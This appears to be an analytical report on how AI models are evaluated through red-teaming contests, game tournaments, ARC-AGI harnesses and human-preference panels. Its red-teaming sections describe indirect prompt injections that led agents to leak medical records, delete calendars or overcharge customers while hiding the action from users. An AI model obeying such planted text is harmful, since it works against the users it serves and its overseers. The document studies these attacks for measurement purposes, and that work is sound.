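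One bad answer is usually not enough to contradict a model card. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who took part in the event and wrote about it for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the model card's claim that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A model that refuses exactly 95% would answer one in 20 on average. It would answer four or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time, so four bad answers in 20 would be good evidence against the claim.

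That calculation assumes the 20 questions are a fair sample. Someone who tried 400 questions and reported only the 20 that worked could "disprove" the claim even if it were true. The organisers logged every prompt and answer so that participants could not hide their failed tries. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

At first, most participants submitted single successes, as they would have in 2023. The judges rejected these, then worried about discouraging people and introduced two prizes: $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then submitted so many single examples of getting past the safeguards that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the change. He stayed, learned to document systematic failures, and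 won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He also won another $350, which equals seven $50 prizes. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments.

Shea-Blymyer also began by getting past the safeguards, and was confused when the rules changed. After talking to an organiser, he realised he should be attacking the model card rather than the model. The card did not mention legal advice, so he tested whether the model would summarise laws that do not exist, and it did. The judges asked him to extend his evidence from eight prompts to 20, and his report won the prize for the best single submission.

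The organisers responded by adding a warning about professional advice to the model card, which may help careful users but did not change the model. Another document already advised against using the model for legal advice, but the organisers had not shown it to participants, so what the participant found was partly a gap in the documentation.

Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. CSET (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than its predecessor and considered it a step forward, but still asked what red-teaming measures. The event attracted fewer than a quarter as many people, though it also lacked the first event's White House partnership. Because it tested only one model, it could not produce a ranking, and its rates applied only to one set-up. The judges discovered during the event that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively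 than they had intended.

The rules also limited which flaws participants could report. On the second day the organisers began requiring submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Such a rule might exclude flaws that are easier to exploit in other languages. IMDA (2026), a Singapore government agency, describes a case from the country's public red-teaming event in which getting a model to reveal protected information took 1.09 hours in English and no time at all in Khmer.

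### Two contests for prize money

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has since run much larger contests. Both of those below concerned AI agents.

The first contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives its design and results. Participants tried to make agents violate their instructions, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records or deleting a user's calendar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second contest, which concentrated on attacks planted in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply.

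| | 2025 agent challenge | Injection contest, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot |
| Chats | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

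The clearest result of both contests is that every model had weaknesses. In 2025, participants broke every model in every scenario. In the later contest they broke every model at least once, although they broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If the judges were right about the successes, these findings hold regardless of uneven effort or prize rules. A developer can study each successful attack and try to fix the cause.

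The organisers also published rates and ranked the models by them. Gray Swan (2025) kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at the developers' request, so the public can't use nearly a third of the 2025 ranking. Developers helped to pay for the contests, and Anthropic, whose models had the lowest rates in both, proposed the second. Hiding the models' names from participants makes favouritism less likely, but readers should know about these ties.

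### What counts as an attempt

In the injection contest, a chat was one attack on one model. The participant saw the model's response, then decided whether to submit it for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 chats. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate per chat, which is reasonable because an attack that the participant saw fail is still a failed attack, even if it was never submitted. But nobody judged the three quarters of chats that participants did not submit. Some of these may have succeeded, particularly when the participant had already beaten the same scenario and had little reason to submit again. The rate per submission avoids this problem but depends on how selective participants are. A model will look far weaker if participants submit only the attacks they are sure succeeded than if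 they submit every attack that might have.

Other events show even wider gaps. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from protected models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) studies Crucible, a website that hosts similar challenges.

| Event or model | Success rate per try | The same results counted another way |
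|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 15.5% of conversations | 42.3% of submissions |
| Secret-extraction contest, 2024 | 4% of conversations | 54% of teams succeeded at least once |
| Crucible | 1.97% of queries | 48.79% of pairings of a user with a challenge |
| Injection contest | 3.2% of chats | 12.8% of submissions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in that contest | 0.5% of chats | 35% of scenarios |

All of these figures can be correct. A company that wants to reassure its customers could quote the middle column, and a critic could quote the right-hand one. The rows aren't comparable, because conversations at DEF CON averaged more than nine messages, while attackers in the injection contest had one chance per chat.

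Even a single paper can contain rates that do not match. Gray Swan's totals for the 2025 challenge imply an overall rate of about 3.5% of chats, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives 12.7% in a breakdown by type of violation. The second figure must use a different denominator or weight the scenarios differently. A reader who compared it with the models' individual rates would therefore wrongly conclude that every model had done much better than average.

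### From one try to a hundred

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 tries and 39% after 100. When p is 8.5%, the highest rate in the contest, the chance is 59% after 10 tries and over 99.9% after 100.

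Tries are not independent, though, because some scenarios are harder than others, so the 39% estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 could never fail in the 24 scenarios where nobody broke it, and was equally weak in each of the other 13. If people had spread their tries evenly, an overall success rate of 0.5% would mean a rate of 1.4% in those 13. Someone who made 100 tries at one scenario chosen at random would then have a 27% chance of success, while someone who knew which scenarios were weak would have a 76% chance.

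Attackers also learn from each response, and an attack that works once may work again in another scenario or on another model. In the injection contest, one person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The next person to obtain such an attack could have a far better than average chance of succeeding on the first try, while a beginner who repeats the same bad idea 100 times may have almost no chance.

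The rate also does not measure how often an agent will fail in ordinary use, because it covers only deliberate attacks and most emails are not attacks. The participants had advantages that real attackers often lack, since they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action would count as a success. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack. That is fair with respect to the attackers' access, but the contest lasted three weeks and paid out $40,000, so an attacker with more time and money could well do better.

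### Who attacks, and for what reward

The 2025 challenge paid for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model in a given scenario. It also had prizes for newcomers and for finding harmless requests that a model refused. The prizes for finding these refusals matter because an agent that refused everything would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero.

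Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people. The top five all had 924 unique successes out of 968 combinations of model and scenario, which suggests that they had run out of targets. The leaderboard therefore ranked those five only by speed. The person in fourth place won $9,262 in all, about $1,900 more than the person in first, because the other prizes rewarded different things.

Paying for unique successes also affects the models' rates, because it changes how people divide their tries between scenarios. Suppose any attack on a model works 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 1% of the time in a hard one. With equal numbers of tries in each, the model's rate is 5.5%. Someone collecting unique successes needs 10 tries on average for the easy scenario and 100 for the hard one, which makes two successes in 110 tries, or 1.8%. Someone who gives up on the hard scenario after 10 tries will record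 about 5.6%.

The results of the 2025 challenge fit this pattern. The five models with the lowest rates each received between 92,000 and 119,000 chats, and the four with the highest rates each received between 57,000 and 76,000. Participants probably kept going longer on models they had not yet broken. This does not make the ranking wrong, since a model that takes more tries to break is more robust in a useful sense. But it means the models faced different mixtures of scenarios, so the size of the gaps between their rates is hard to interpret.

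In the injection contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, the submissions and the successes. Dziemian and colleagues argue that effort was fairly even across models, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and those with higher attack success rates did not have noticeably more attackers. These counts are only partly reassuring, because they do not show how much time the best attackers spent on each model. If 50 people produce nearly all the activity, a model's rate depends heavily on that time.

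Repeated tries by the same people also make small gaps look more certain than they are. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.47% with thinking turned on and 1.61% with it off. If the chats were independent, that difference would be nearly three standard errors, enough to call it real. But participants averaged about 55 chats each with the thinking version. If one person's results have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example about arena voters, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The skew towards a few heavy participants would weaken the evidence further.

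Models added late are tested under different conditions. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 towards the end of the 2025 challenge, after participants had had weeks to refine their attacks. It received only 13,958 chats and finished sixth, with a rate of 2.50%. The researchers warn that its late addition may have inflated its rate, and so worsened its rank. In the injection contest, GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds, so it was not tested on the first round's scenarios.

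Very large gaps are more informative. Attacks in the injection contest succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at 17 times the rate they did against Claude Opus 4.5, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable as the number of tries grew. Attackers' effort would have to be extremely uneven to produce a gap that large. Robustness was only weakly correlated with scores on a difficult science test, too weakly to distinguish from chance with 13 models, so a general ranking of ability would have been a poor substitute for attacking the models.

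### When the judge is wrong

An attempt counts as a success only if somebody decides that the model failed. At DEF CON in 2023, one challenge was to make a model claim that some groups of people are less valuable than others. A participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions. According to CyberScoop, the judges disagreed about whether this was a failure. Some thought the model had only described the profession's value to society.

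Gray Swan's contests needed automatic judges to handle so many attacks. In 2025 these were computer programs, language models or both. Participants who disagreed with a rejection could appeal a limited number of times each day, first to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Appeals corrected some wrong rejections, but participants had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted their attack, so the process could only raise the attack success rates.

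The organisers found such cases when they checked a sample of submissions by hand. In one scenario, the agent was not supposed to write in French, and the judge accepted an answer that repeated the word "week-end" 100 times. Another scenario required the agent to overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong, but the judge accepted a sale that the agent had been misled into thinking was proper. Participants had satisfied the wording of the rules without producing the failure the organisers wanted to study.

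Even a small rate of false successes matters for the most robust models. Participants in the injection contest submitted a quarter of their chats overall. Suppose that share was the same for every model, and the judges wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attacks they submitted. Claude Opus 4.5 had about 12,000 chats, so some 30 of its roughly 60 successes would be false, doubling its measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 19,600 chats, would also have about 30 false successes, but these would be only 2% of its successes.

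A true success may not be repeatable either, because a model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had first broken, many failed, though at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models. The contest tested each attack only once per model, so it could not distinguish attacks that always work from those that succeeded by chance.

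### Giving every model the same attacks

The organisers of the injection contest tried to make the models' results more comparable by giving each participant a different set of random names for the models, sorting the names alphabetically and selecting the first by default. The default model was therefore random, and people could not easily tell one another which name was the easy target. In 2025 the models had names such as Capella and Polaris, which were apparently the same for everyone. Even with random names, an experienced participant can recognise a model by its style, which was easy in earlier experiments on arenas, or move to a weaker model after a few failures.

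Fixed scenarios also helped, because each one specified the user's request, where the attacker could insert text, the harmful action, and the conditions for success. Success therefore meant the same thing for every model that attempted a scenario, unlike in the broad challenges at DEF CON in 2023. However, three models could not process images and skipped the eight scenarios where an agent operates a computer screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on those scenarios, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used other tools, so comparing it with a model that skipped them is unfair to Gemini. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three.

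For 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its commands with the one the attacker wanted. Such a check gives the same result every time, and the quality of the agent's writing doesn't affect it. In 32 of those scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's reply, mainly for whether it concealed what had happened. The pass mark was 7 out of 10, which the organisers took from earlier contests and did not test on these data. A different pass mark could have changed the rates, and by more for some models than for others.

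The strongest remedy is to collect successful attacks and replay them on every model, so that attackers' choice of targets doesn't affect the result. After the 2025 challenge, the researchers selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly 100%. These rates are much higher than the contest's because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model.

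Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks against their 13 models and two others. They used only 2,449 of these attacks on the four models that could not process images.

| Model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not entered | 16% |
| Kimi K2 with thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

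Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the worst rate in the contest, but it did better in the replay than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its poor result in the contest was probably due in part to where participants had concentrated their efforts and in part to the computer-screen scenarios.

Replaying attacks removes differences in effort during the test, but the results still depend on which attacks the contest produced. The researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 344 that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the 276 that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark with more attacks taken from robust models would give every model a higher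 failure rate and might change their ranking.

A model that was not in the contest also has an advantage, because nobody designed an attack against it. This advantage can't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks designed against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, about 37% of the other attacks must also have worked on it, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate. But a contest that included Gemini 3 Pro might have found weaknesses that the old attacks missed.

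Collected attacks also become less useful as tests as developers learn from them. Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models, which helps them fix weaknesses, but a model trained on those attacks may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones. The organisers kept most of the attacks private and plan to hold further contests, with new scenarios and current models each time.

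## What do live tournaments and prize contests show about models?

Games avoid the disputes over judging that arose in the red-teaming contests, because the rules determine the winner and a model gains nothing by presenting its moves well. Games also get harder as the opponents improve. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives these reasons for launching, in August 2025, Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where language models play one another. Google owns Kaggle and has its own models on the site, so it has an interest in the results. It publishes the game software and the harnesses so that others can check them.

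### A knockout and a ranking

The site opened with a three-day knockout chess exhibition between eight models from six developers. According to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), the organisers had arranged live commentary by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, and a closing review by Magnus Carlsen. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* states that each match lasted up to four games and that the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

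The ranking came from a separate set of games. Google had each pair of the eight models play more than a hundred times, for a total of over 2,800 games. The seven knockout matches took at most 28 games, not counting tie-breaks.

A match that short often eliminates the better player. Suppose one model wins 60% of its games against every rival, no game is drawn, and one extra game settles a 2–2 tie. Then

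P(win a match) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.683

The three terms are the chances of winning 3–0, winning 3–1, and winning after a tie. A model must win three matches in a row to take the title, and the chance of that is 0.683³, or about 0.32. So the strongest model, rated about 70 points above every other model in the field, misses the title about two-thirds of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other win rates. The last column assumes that the seven rivals are equal to one another.

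| Best model's win rate per game | Wins a match | Wins the knockout | Comes first after 100 games per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 21% | about 90% |
| 60% | 68% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Even in the long version, each model's rating has a margin of error of about 26 points after 700 games, by the formula used earlier for arena votes, so the ratings don't separate models of nearly equal strength. But a knockout reveals almost nothing about most of its entrants. Four of the eight models drop out after playing a single opponent, and the bracket doesn't rank those four.

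Kaggle can also add new models to a ranking at any time. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the top two chess ratings belonged to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had been in the show.

Giving every pair the same number of games, say 100, is simple, but it wastes games on lopsided pairs and gives too few to close ones. By the sample-size formula for votes, detecting the better model takes about 14 games when it wins 80% of the time, but nearly 780 when it wins 55%. Organisers could move games from settled pairs to unsettled ones, as long as they fix the stopping rule beforehand. If they check after every game and stop as soon as the gap looks convincing, they will too often conclude that equal models differ.

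### Poker, Werewolf and luck

In February 2026 Kaggle added two games in which, unlike in chess, players have to act on incomplete information. One was heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em poker. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a tournament, streamed from 2 to 4 February, and Kaggle planned to release the final leaderboard only afterwards. Kaggle had used the leaderboard to choose the contestants, so the tournament mainly added suspense.

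Kelly writes that models must overcome the luck of the deal by working out what their opponents hold. Skill can overcome that luck, but only over a great many hands. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes. Suppose a model gains an average of 0.1 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. Detecting that advantage four times in five would take (2.8 × 10 / 0.1)², or about 78,000 hands, far more than a few evenings of televised poker would provide.

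A standard way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal every hand twice with the players' cards swapped, so each model plays both sides. If that halved the standard deviation, about 20,000 hands would be enough. In the announcement, Kelly leaves Kaggle's own method to a separate technical post. Without knowing how many hands were played and how the organizers accounted for luck, a spectator can't tell whether the winner of a poker tournament played better or drew better cards.

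The other new game was Werewolf, in which most players are "villagers" who talk and vote to identify a few hidden "werewolves". Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led this leaderboard too. Villagers win or lose as a team, so a weak model can win because its teammates reasoned well. The organisers therefore need many games with changing teams to estimate what each model contributed.

A model also has to play both roles. Kelly presents this as useful for safety research because the game tests how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives. A single rating is a poor summary for that purpose, since a model could earn the same high rating by catching liars or by lying well, and a safety researcher would react very differently to the two.

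### Losing by breaking the rules

Language models also lose games in ways that human players rarely do. Chess.com noted before the August show that the models sometimes make illegal moves or resign for absurd reasons. If an illegal move forfeits the game, the final score reflects both how well a model plays and how often it breaks the rules.

Suppose models A and B play 100 games. B forfeits 20 of them and A forfeits 5. Of the other 75 games, B wins 45 and A wins 30. Each model then has 50 wins, so they would get equal ordinary ratings. But B wins 60% of the games in which both models follow the rules, and A forfeits a quarter as often as B.

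*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses a statistical model with two parts. The first predicts whether a match will end early because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves. The second predicts a win, draw or loss among the matches that finish. Both parts use the same small set of numbers describing each AI model's skills and each game's demands, so results in one game help predict results in another.

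The data came from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and covered 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches, some with human players. That averages less than one match per pair of models per game, which is too few to say much about most pairings without pooling information across games.

Separating the two weaknesses also helps a developer decide what to fix. B might only need a list of legal moves in each prompt, which would change the harness rather than the model.

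### One model, several scores

The largest known harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It receives no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out the rules and the goal from what its actions do. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, and reasoning does not count as an action.

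To score 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median number among the people who finished that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48%.

OpenAI looked into the test because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI found two causes of the low score in the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, and it cut off the oldest part of that record once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model kept having to work out the same game again.

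OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, keeping the reasoning between moves and using compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that it used one set-up for everybody to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It later began reporting two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer designed for its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this mattered for one model at several levels of reasoning effort:

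| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than without the adapter at maximum effort, and the adapter runs cost less. The 35.2% for no reasoning is odd because it is twice the score for low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the table doesn't establish whether that gap would appear again. Cost is an obvious obstacle to repeating the runs, since the Standard runs cost between about $26,000 and $50,000 each, well over the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

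Readers can easily compare scores that came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over 7.8%.

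The same problem ran through the ARC Prize results of December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the Standard scores below, and the higher ones are on ARC Prize's *Results* page:

| Model | Standard harness | Score on ARC Prize's results page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal attributes the higher GPT and Gemini scores to the adapter, which presumably raised Claude's too. The choice of harness changes which model leads and how far apart the models seem, with the gap between first and third falling from 31 points to less than three.

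Neither harness is neutral. OpenAI reasonably argues that people use its models with memory switched on, so a test without memory doesn't measure the product they use. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use a model through its developer's own software. ARC Prize wants to compare models without such help, and a shared interface is a reasonable way to do that. But a shared interface still suits some models better than others. If the harness discards stored reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more than a model that writes good notes for itself.

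A harness can also contain much of the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The high score mostly reflected what people had put into the harness.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took a more general approach. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35%. Part of that gain may be luck, because they reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. A model with a 50% chance of solving a game on each try has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two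 tries. Still, second tries alone could hardly account for a rise of 82 points.

### How the hidden test works

The public games are open to anyone, so developers can practise on them. ARC Prize therefore keeps two other groups of tasks secret. It uses one of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers and so must be sent the tasks over the internet. The developers must agree not to keep any of the data. ARC Prize admits that some of it could leak over time and plans to replace the benchmark about once a year.

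The prize contest uses the private set, whose tasks never leave the organisers' control. Teams upload a complete program to Kaggle, which runs it without internet access, so the program cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. Under the ARC Prize rules, teams must also publish their code before they receive their private scores, so they cannot wait for a good result before deciding whether to share their method. Repeated entries can still slowly reveal information about a hidden test, and teams submitted 98,208 entries in 2026.

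Participation grew from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest to 8,466 across the two 2026 contests. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static grid puzzles, rose from 24% to 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, achieved the 91.25% score on the hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, the best team reached 72.56%, and the grand prize remains unclaimed.

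These scores measure whole systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes entries that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards of the two contests. Both used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For the static puzzles, several agents separately wrote and tested programs, and another revised their answers. For the games, agents saved both confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they could read later. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. A contest like this is good evidence of what a skilled team can build with an open model on a few processors, but not of how that model would compare with another in the same software.

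Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but even better security can't stop a developer from training it on very similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation explains how a developer could do this with the older puzzles, by having a model generate new ones, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times.

The Foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, such as 3 to green, although the prompt never mentioned colours or the name of the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, which makes a high score weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar tasks. The Foundation advises making hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones.

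ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. For ARC-AGI-3, it expects higher scores on the semi-private set because the public games are harder. But in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference is within the 15 points that ARC Prize allows when it verifies outside entries, and a few games could account for it at such low scores.

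### One playthrough on a stream

In some of the most popular demonstrations, a model plays a video game while people watch, with no ranking or hidden test. OpenAI cites two such streams as evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. In one, the model finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that showed it only the screen. In the other, streamed by Epoch AI, it won Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a tower of random encounters.

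OpenAI reports these wins without saying how many attempts it made. One win proves that the model can finish the game, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model would do so. One success in one try is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100%. If there were also unreported failures, that range is too high. A model that finishes one run in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries.

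The choice of game also matters. FireRed came out in 2004, and the web has many guides to it. Losing a battle sends the player back only a short way, so a model that keeps trying can recover from nearly any mistake. In Slay the Spire, defeat ends the run, and the encounters change from run to run. OpenAI also mentions that the same model won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. This was only one run, but the model could not have memorised a guide to the game.

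Take Take Take promised chess audiences that they would see why the models chose their moves, because each model commented on its own play. The commentary makes the games easier to follow and can expose obvious confusion about the position. But the model generates the commentary too, and it may not describe what actually produced the move.

### Does skill at games carry over?

Skill at a game is evidence of other abilities only when the player acquired it in a general way. Google argues that planning and adapting under pressure in a game resemble the thinking needed in science and business, but its announcement includes a counterexample in Stockfish, a program that can only play chess yet would beat every language model in the show.

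Chess.com put the models of August 2025 at about the level of an amateur chess player. Their developers had not built them for chess, so the better ones were presumably drawing on broader abilities. Chess results would become a weaker sign of those abilities if developers began training for the leaderboard.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* tests whether the skills it estimates from games predict how well models solve mathematical problems. Some success is almost guaranteed, because newer and larger models tend to be better at both games and mathematics. A more demanding test would be whether game results improve a prediction that already includes a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they do not, the games are entertaining but add nothing to what other tests already show.

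The ARC Prize Foundation claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only test that precisely identified the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 then accompanied the rise of useful coding agents. However, the Foundation is interpreting its own benchmark, and many other scores were rising at the same time. Low scores on such a test can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, when it was already solving open problems in mathematics, so anyone who treated that score as a measure of its reasoning would have badly underestimated it.

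ARC Prize is more careful about interpreting high scores. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not treat it as proof of human-level general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

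## Which designs keep both participation and diagnostic value?

A live tournament can entertain its audience with a short knockout and rank the models from a separate, much longer set of games. Arenas and prize contests can do something similar by keeping the public part open and quick and applying stricter rules only where they affect the score. Some of these rules cost money, slow the evaluation or reduce the number of votes, while others have almost no drawbacks.

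### Paying a balanced panel

Arena voters are self-selected, so nobody knows whom they represent. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an alternative called HUMAINE. All three authors work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited panels matter.

The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants picked their own topics and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then chose the better model overall and on four narrower questions. These covered how well it did the task, how it communicated, how smoothly it adapted, and how trustworthy and safe it seemed. A session typically took 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words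 or kept pasting the same message. The researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

The statistical model estimates how each group's preferences differ from the average, then weights each group by its share of the census population. If people over 55 make up a third of a panel but 40% of adults, their preferences count for 40% of the result.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in those groups. Ranks also vary by chance when groups are small, but the groups were of similar size, so chance is unlikely to explain why age stood out. Age was still the largest source of disagreement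 when Gemini 3 Pro later led the ranking, according to Prolific's *Product Updates*.

The panel made about 24,000 comparisons at £2.25 each, or roughly £54,000 in pay. Each of the 28 models took part in about 1,700 comparisons, which by the earlier formula gives a margin of error of about 16 rating points. Arena gets smaller margins from unpaid visitors, but readers know more about whose preferences the panel measures. Census weights correct only for the traits that the researchers recorded, and people who sign up for paid studies may differ from the rest of the population in other ways.

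HUMAINE differs from Arena in its questions as well as its judges. Requests for information made up 71.5% of HUMAINE conversations and technical assistance 2.4%, while about 30% of Arena prompts in 2025 concerned programming and software development. Any disagreement between the two rankings may therefore come from the questions rather than the judges' demographics.

Narrower questions can also produce fewer decisions. Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, so 1,000 comparisons produced about 900 overall decisions and 350 on the narrower question. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations may rarely bring out the difference. Petrova and colleagues suggest building special scenarios to test such qualities, which would give participants less freedom to choose the topic.

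### Expert voters and recorded reasons

An arena can also count only votes from people who know the subject. In November 2025 Arena opened Arena Expert, a leaderboard that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 1,460 points to 1,465 in the general ranking but led by 1,545 to 1,440 on expert prompts. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 38,000 votes on direct comparisons between two models, while detecting a 105-point gap takes about 80.

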